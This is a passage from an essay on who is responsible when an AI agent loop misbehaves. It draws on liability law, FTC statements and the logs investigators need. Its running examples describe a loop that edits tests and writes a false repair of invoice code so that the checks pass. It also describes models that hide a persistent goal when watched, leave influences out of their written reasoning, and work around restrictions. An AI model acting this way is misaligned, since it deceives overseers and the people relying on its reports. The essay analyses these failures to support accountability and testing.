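Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some training carries over, but it warns against assuming that any given training has. If a developer assures the invented company that it has trained the model not to cheat, the company therefore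 has reason to test the loop again instead of relying on that assurance.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that alignment training has the same weakness as questionnaires when developers train a model on short conversations and then put it in a scaffold.

Permissions limit the damage a loop can do, even if no one knows whose goal is behind it. This is why Brinsa puts access ahead of instructions in the PocketOS case. But in the invoice example, the loop needs permission to change the invoice code, and that permission is enough to write a false repair.

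Attribution also affects corrigibility, which is whether a system tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. If a goal exists only in the prompt, a developer can remove it by deleting the sentence that states it. But a model with a persistent goal could behave well when it believes its developers are watching, and training might then reward it for hiding the goal. A developer who suspects this should test the retrained model in situations where it has no sign that anyone is checking for that goal.

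### The records an investigator needs

Someone who tries to attribute the edit afterwards needs more than the user's request and the loop's final message.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact input to each call, and who wrote each part | Which goals and bans were active, and where they came from |
| The model's raw output, and the operation the scaffold ran | Whether the scaffold misread or replaced a tool call |
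| Full tool results, as well as any summaries | Whether the model received accurate feedback |
| Permissions, approvals and refusals | What the loop could do, and whether it tried to get around a block |
| The model's version and settings, and the scaffold's code | Whether anyone can run the same loop again |
| A copy of the files from just before the edit | What happens when an investigator restarts the run with one part changed |

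An investigator needs the second row to tell the lucky parsing fault from a competent repair, and to find the contractor's layer that replaced the model's calls. Without the third row, the run with invented test results would look as if the model had carefully corrected its own mistakes.

The last two rows matter because attribution often depends on what would have happened under different conditions, which a log doesn't record. Anthropic needed what both rows list to rerun the Mythos 5 incident. The deploying company also doesn't have access to some records. For example, an investigator would need the developer's records of the training tasks and rewards to find out whether training rewarded passing tests by any means.

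Regulators have begun to ask for some of this. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that US companies will need tamper-proof logs of individual instructions, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such a log can show who gave an order, but not whether the loop edited the test because of that order or because of something in its training.

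Several loops working together need further records. Srinivasan (2026) calls for logging at every handoff and for identity standards that connect each agent to its developer, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can tell who is responsible for the agents it records.

The record should also include the model's written reasoning. It can mention a file nobody thought to check, or show that the model had represented the invoices as still wrong, which helps in judging whether the final message was a lie. Reviewers can also use it to choose which sentence to leave out in a rerun.

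A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence. Models have followed a hint without mentioning it, settled on a move hundreds of tokens before announcing it, and explained choices they had never made. Users may see only part of the reasoning because the developer encrypts the rest. If a developer trained a model to stop writing about edits to tests, the reasoning would look better whether or not the edits stopped. An investigator should get the reasoning early and check it against the operations and the reruns.

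### Responsibility without a machine's intentions

Knowing whose goal a loop acted on is not enough to decide who should pay for the damage. When a delivery driver speeds to finish early and hits a cyclist, the goal of finishing early is the driver's, but the employer may have to pay. A manufacturer may also have to pay when its kettle explodes and injures someone, even though nobody had the goal of causing harm.

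The law is harder to apply where liability depends on intention. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that AI agents are not independent of their creators but thinks hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. If a loop breaks into a company's systems and nobody at its developer wanted this, the developer can say it didn't intend the access, and a court cannot convict the loop, because it is not a person.

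Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this gap in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They hold that AI programs, at least current ones, lack intentions in the human sense but act on behalf of people and create risks for others. If liability required an intention, people could escape it by using a program to do what they would be liable for doing themselves. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose objective standards, which the law already uses in many areas. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program would have to meet these standards, because they are the ones who can reduce the risk.

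A court considering the edited test would ask whether the company should have foreseen that the loop might cheat, not whether the loop wanted a clean test run. The loop had orders to pass every test and no way to report failure, and published experiments on exactly this behaviour would make it hard for the company to deny that cheating was foreseeable.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal doesn't depend on their premise, which is one side of the dispute about machine minds. Someone who believes the loop intentionally edited the test can still support holding the company to an objective standard, much as the driver's intentions don't excuse the employer.

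Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said that as long as he was chairman he would resist the idea that AI agents have "wills and desires of their own". He compared such an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

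The comparison to a hammer settles less than it seems to, because several parties control a loop, not just one. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the wrong person, the harm comes from the combination of instructions, access and product design, even though the employee's request was harmless. The European think tank interface calls this the problem of "many hands".

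Ferguson has not always been willing to hold developers liable for what others do with their products. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson's position was that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. In Austin, Ferguson said how he intends to enforce existing law, but his remarks do not bind a court.

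Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, writes that existing law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. One way to draw that line is to ask whether anyone is guiding the loop's steps. A user who gives a loop a task, sees its results and can stop it is still delegating. If the loop finds a way around each restriction faster than anyone can respond, nobody is guiding its steps, though somebody decided to start it under those conditions. Similarly, the law holds a driver who falls asleep responsible for having driven while exhausted, even though the driver does nothing intentionally at the moment of the crash.

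Lawyers disagree about whether existing law is enough to hold the right party liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, who thinks US courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Injured people would then have to prove that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms for reasonable practice are still emerging. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Maarten Herbosch thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

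Attribution matters much more under negligence than under strict liability. To decide who was careless, a court has to know whether the developer should have noticed a tendency in the model or the deploying company should have changed its stopping rule. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a rule that would avoid this inquiry by making whoever runs a model responsible for what it does, even if another company built it. The rule would give customers a strong reason to choose safe models, but it would also make the deploying company pay for a flaw it had no way of finding, while the developer of a freely downloadable model might pay nothing.

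The post also proposes extending criminal liability to these companies, just as a corporation can be guilty of a crime an employee commits on its behalf. Many crimes require intention, so this would again raise the question of what the loop intended, unless the law presumed the answer, as Ayres and Balkin suggest.

### The costs of being wrong

If a company blames the model for edits that the company's own prompt and stopping rule produced, it may escape criticism and leave the prompt and rule unchanged. California has tried to rule out this excuse with its law AB 316, which, according to Srinivasan, establishes that people can't disclaim responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that defends the same principle for civil cases.

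The opposite error is to treat the model as a mere tool when it has a persistent goal. The company rewrites its prompt to ban the edits, they stop, and everyone concludes that the original instructions caused them. The same model then takes shortcuts in a hospital's or a bank's loop, where nobody has banned them and they may look quite different.

A rough calculation shows when it is worth looking for such a goal. Let q be the probability that the model has one, d the chance that a set of tests would reveal it, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of the tests. Testing is worthwhile if

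q × d × L > c

If q is 2% and d is 50%, the tests are worth running whenever the loss would be more than 100 times their cost. The loss may not be that large for a small company with one loop, but it could easily be for a developer whose model runs in thousands of loops. Such a developer should therefore usually run the tests, even when a customer's prompt seems to explain the incident.

If responsibility depends on foreseeable risk and reasonable care, testing the model for goals doesn't have to excuse anyone. A developer that finds a persistent goal has learned that its product is more dangerous than it thought, so it can reasonably be expected to do more. If Ferguson's denial that agents have desires discouraged developers from looking for goals, it would make the second error more likely.

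Liability could discourage them too. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, although society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. A rule like Ferguson's in the Rytr case, which makes liability depend on what a provider knows or has reason to know, could strengthen that incentive. Calo is more hopeful and expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Much depends on whether courts treat a failure to look for risks as negligence. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly before any harm occurs.
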